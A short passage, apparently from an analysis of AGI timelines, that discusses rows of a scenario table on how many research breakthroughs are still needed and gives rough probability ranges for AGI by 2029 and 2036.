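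The row that counts from 1956 is hard to defend, since hardly anyone still uses the methods of the first 50 years. The row for four breakthroughs is easier to defend, because Hassabis lists six gaps. One breakthrough every five years is a rough guess. Hassabis's two examples of breakthroughs of the size he means, AlphaGo and the Transformer, came within two years of each other, and he named none from the nine years since. If AI doubles the assumed pace, the chance of two breakthroughs within three years rises from 12 to 34 percent.

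Leaving out the most extreme rows, a reasonable range for the chance of AGI is about 10 to 30 percent by the end of 2029 and 25 to 60 percent by the end of 2036. The chance is considerably higher for the narrower milestone of year-long checkable work. The number of missing breakthroughs affects these estimates most. Going from two to four lowers the ten-year chance by 45 percentage points, which is more than the increase from doubling the post-2012 pace of research.
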